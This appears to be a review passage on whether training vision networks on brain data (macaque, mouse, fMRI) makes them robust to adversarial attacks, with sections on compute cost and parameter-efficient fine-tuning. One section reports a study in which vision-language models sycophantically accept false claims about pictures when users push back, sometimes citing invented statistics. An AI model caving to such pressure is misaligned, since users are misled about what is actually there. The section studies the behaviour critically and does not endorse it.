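The core can also be a source of robustness that doesn't come from the brain data. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes twins of macaque V1 and V4 neurons. The researchers took the V4 twin's features from a ResNet50 that had already gone through adversarial training, and fitted only a linear readout to the monkey data. Even so, predictions reached the required accuracy for 52% of the V4 neurons, compared with 84% in V1. Using pretrained features is a sensible way to study neurons, and the researchers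 were not trying to make a classifier robust. But if a classifier trained with this twin became harder to fool, the adversarial training might be the reason.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that models built on robustified networks respond to small image changes along brain-like directions, while models built on standard networks don't. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a fragile model of the brain and one that already contains the robustness they hope to get from the brain. To separate the effect of the core network from the effect of the brain data, they could fit a second readout to shuffled brain responses on the same robust core. An even more important comparison would be a classifier trained directly on the robust core's features, without brain data.

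### Learning from a robust teacher

Mineault and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation that used an artificial network in place of the brain. They adversarially trained a small convolutional network on MNIST-1D, an artificial dataset of one-dimensional signals based on handwritten digits. This network then served as a teacher, labelling clean examples for student networks. Some students learned only the labels, while others also learned to match the teacher's representational similarities at all three convolutional layers.

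With the smallest training set, students trained only on the labels classified 45% of attacked examples correctly. Matching the similarities raised this to 62%, and adversarial training of the student raised it to 68%. Matching on clean examples therefore achieved about three quarters of the gain from adversarial training. In the mouse study, neural regularization closed only about 3% of the gap, measured by the size of the perturbation needed to fool the network.

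The simulation was a best case because the teacher was known to be robust and the student had access to all of its activity without noise. When Mineault and colleagues ran a similar simulation on CIFAR-10, the gain shrank and eventually disappeared as they added noise to the teacher's activity. They take this as a reason to use digital twins, which remove noise. But a twin can't restore information that the recordings never contained, such as the activity of unrecorded neurons.

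The teacher's robustness is also less certain when the teacher is a brain. The roadmap assumes that primates are not sensitive to adversarial examples, but researchers who attacked macaque IT found neurons that were no more stable than units in adversarially trained networks. Mineault and colleagues consider the shortage of recorded responses to adversarial pictures a major bottleneck and recommend collecting many more. These recordings would help show how the brain copes with such pictures, but using them as training targets could backfire, because a network that faithfully copied a neuron's disrupted responses would learn the disruption too.

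Mineault and colleagues say there is no theory of why training on brain responses makes networks robust, and see a "rather narrow" direct path from neural data to more robust AI. They are more optimistic that understanding the brain will inspire new algorithms. They also criticize the existing experiments for comparing brain-trained networks with undefended ones. Their table of earlier results lists accuracy gains of 9.0% to 37.1%, all over undefended networks, and the two largest come from VOneNet's hand-built V1 stage.

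In the same table, Dapello and colleagues' IT-aligned network gains 20.9% under an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.001. This shows that IT data can change a network's behaviour under attack, but the budget was small. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, it was about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file and about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255.

### Larger networks and the cost of training

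Pirlot and colleagues repeated their experiment with ResNet-50, a better network with 50 layers, and found that the benefit of macaque V1 data nearly vanished. They attached the neural loss to the layer that other researchers had found to be most brain-like.

| Network | Without neural data | Best result with neural data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORnet-Z | 47.4% | 52.3% ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 4.9 points |
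| ResNet-50 | 68.14% | 68.61% ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 0.47 points |

The ResNet-50 gain amounts to 47 more correct answers per 10,000 pictures, averaged over only three random starts. At weights of 0.25 and 0.5, the neural data made the network less accurate. Pirlot and colleagues suggest that a network that already builds precise representations has less to gain from the regularizer. The gain may also be small because the neural term mostly prevents overfitting, which the ResNet-50 training already limited by using altered copies of the pictures and a gradually falling learning rate.

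The test measured accuracy on clean pictures, so it doesn't show that the robustness gain also vanishes. Co-training on human scalp recordings did make a network of the same kind more resistant to attack. But ResNet-50 is small by current standards, with about 25 million parameters, and there appears to be no published test of whether neural regularization makes a much larger vision model more robust.

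Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Jain and colleagues report that an epoch took 14 seconds for their ordinary network, 49 seconds with targets from one brain area and 77 seconds with targets from three. Adversarial training computes an attack on every batch before learning from it. With a seven-step attack, each batch needs about eight passes through the network and back instead of one, so the 14-second epoch would take roughly 112 seconds. A one-step attack would bring that down to about 28 seconds, but training on it can leave a network defenceless against stronger attacks.

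Aligning Jain and colleagues' network therefore probably took somewhat less time than standard adversarial training would have. Because their classifier is so small, the extra alignment networks account for a good part of that time, and their share would be smaller in a large model. These figures leave out the cost of the recordings. Public data is free, but recording from the same V4 neurons for 26 hours is very expensive.

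Brain data could be worth their cost if they made networks more robust than adversarial training alone does. Mineault and colleagues note that the most robust CIFAR networks took about as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT. At that scale, one more percentage point of robustness requires about twice the computation. In their MNIST-1D simulation, combining similarity matching with adversarial training gave up to one point more than adversarial training alone. If recordings from a real brain gave a leading network the same gain, they might halve the very large cost of training it to that level of robustness, but no experiment has yet shown that they can.

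### Vision-language models under pressure

Many current systems answer questions about pictures instead of sorting them into fixed classes. A vision-language model does this by passing the output of an image network, called the vision encoder, to a language model. Such models can be sycophantic, meaning that they give up a correct answer because the user disagrees. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked whether models with more brain-like vision encoders are less sycophantic.

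One study compared 12 publicly available models with between 256 million and 10 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers used linear regression to predict eight people's fMRI responses from the vision encoder's output. They measured brain alignment as the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new pictures. They then showed each model pictures with 6,400 false claims, such as that a clearly visible dog was not there, and asked it to agree or disagree. If the model disagreed, they sent a second message that pressed it harder, for example by citing invented statistics or an expert.

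The models accepted between 3.7% and 99.5% of the false claims. Those with higher alignment to early visual areas (V1 to V3, plus part of V4) tended to accept fewer, with a correlation of −0.44. Alignment with areas that respond most to faces, bodies or words had almost no relationship with sycophancy. Shah and colleagues suggest that accurate low-level vision helps keep a model's answers consistent with what is in the picture. In support, they found the strongest correlation, −0.60, for claims that a visible object was absent.

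The statistical evidence is weak. A correlation of −0.44 accounts for about 19% of the variation between models, and a one-sided permutation test gave $p = 0.071$, above the usual threshold. The result for absent objects had $p = 0.040$, but it was one of 30 combinations tested and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Shah and colleagues call the relationship reliable partly because it stayed negative whichever model they left out. This is limited support, because any two of those 12 tests share ten of their 11 models.

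The test is also flawed because every claim was false, so a model that always answered "disagree" would get a perfect score without looking at the picture. The least sycophantic model rejected practically every claim in the first round. Three others, one of them at most about five times the size of the other two, accepted exactly 80.7% of first-round claims, which suggests that something other than the picture determined many of their answers. Adding true claims would show whether the resistant models see better or just tend to disagree.

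The study is purely correlational, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and some of its own cases fit the explanation badly. Qwen2-VL-2B had the highest alignment with early visual cortex but accepted 73.1% of the false claims. Its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had lower alignment and accepted only 8.5%. Differences in language model training could easily explain this. Shah and colleagues propose the right next step, which is to train a vision encoder to match V1 to V3 and measure sycophancy again. Until someone does that, the study justifies trying neural regularization on such models but doesn't show that it works.

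### Fine-tuning large models on brain data

Researchers can now adapt very large models to brain data at a reasonable cost. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, worked with nine models that process video, sound and text, the largest of which has 104 billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction:

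$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so the correction $BA$ needs only about 131,000 numbers. Such a small correction suits brain data, which are far too scarce to set billions of weights.

The fMRI data came from four people who watched the television series *Friends*. For all nine models, adding the correction improved predictions of brain activity over training only a readout, raising the average correlation by between 0.032 and 0.066. For Qwen3-Omni, one of the nine, the correction had 8.9 million parameters and the readout another 52 million. Changing all 20 billion weights below the readout worked no better. The correction also kept 97% of its benefit when applied to a person whose data it hadn't been trained on.

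That last result is encouraging because it suggests that the models learned something people have in common. Ying and colleagues also showed that the models' predictions generalize to films unlike the training material. But they judged the models by how well they predict brain activity, and a model can get better at that and still be just as easy to fool. Their adapted models would be a convenient starting point for testing robustness on a much larger scale than before.

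Earlier work on speech came closer to measuring a practical benefit. Mineault and colleagues describe an experiment in which Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned three families of speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The models then did better on other language tasks. This shows that brain data can improve a pretrained model on tasks other than predicting brain responses, though better performance on ordinary tasks doesn't show that a model is more robust to attack.

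### What brain data would have to beat

A developer choosing a robustness method would compare brain data with adversarial training at the same total cost, so gains over an undefended network would be of little help. To be worth using, brain targets would have to make an adversarially trained network more robust, or give similar protection with less computation or a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images.

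Larger training sets are another alternative to brain data for improving robustness, especially to common corruptions. A dataset drawn from a large part of the internet already includes many foggy, blurred and badly compressed pictures. Mineault and colleagues doubt that any dataset can cover every rare combination of conditions, which leaves room for other methods. But most of the corruption gains from neural data have been found in small networks that label only about half of clean pictures correctly, and a model trained on far more data may already have those gains.

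Brain recordings may struggle most to outperform substitutes that are easier to obtain. Similarities between images' pixels can replace recordings from mouse V1, and data on human behaviour might replace some of the information in recordings from later visual areas. Mineault and colleagues describe a method in which researchers train a teacher model on people's judgements of which pictures are most alike. They use the teacher to generate many more judgements, then fine-tune large vision models on them. The fine-tuned models handle distribution shifts better.

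In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked people to click on the parts of a picture that matter for recognizing it, then trained networks to focus on those parts. The networks relied less on fine detail, resisted L2 attacks better and became more similar to neurons in macaque IT. Clicks are much easier to collect than recordings from a monkey's brain, and training on them produced several of the changes that researchers hope to get from IT data.

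Mineault and colleagues expect brain data to be most valuable where people can't easily provide the information another way, as with moral judgements, intuitions about other people or the steps of a complicated decision. Everyday object recognition is very different, because people can name what is in a picture in about a second. To help with this task, brain recordings would have to contain useful information about vision that labels, similarity judgements and clicks don't. A robustness experiment could test this by comparing these sources of targets on the same budget.
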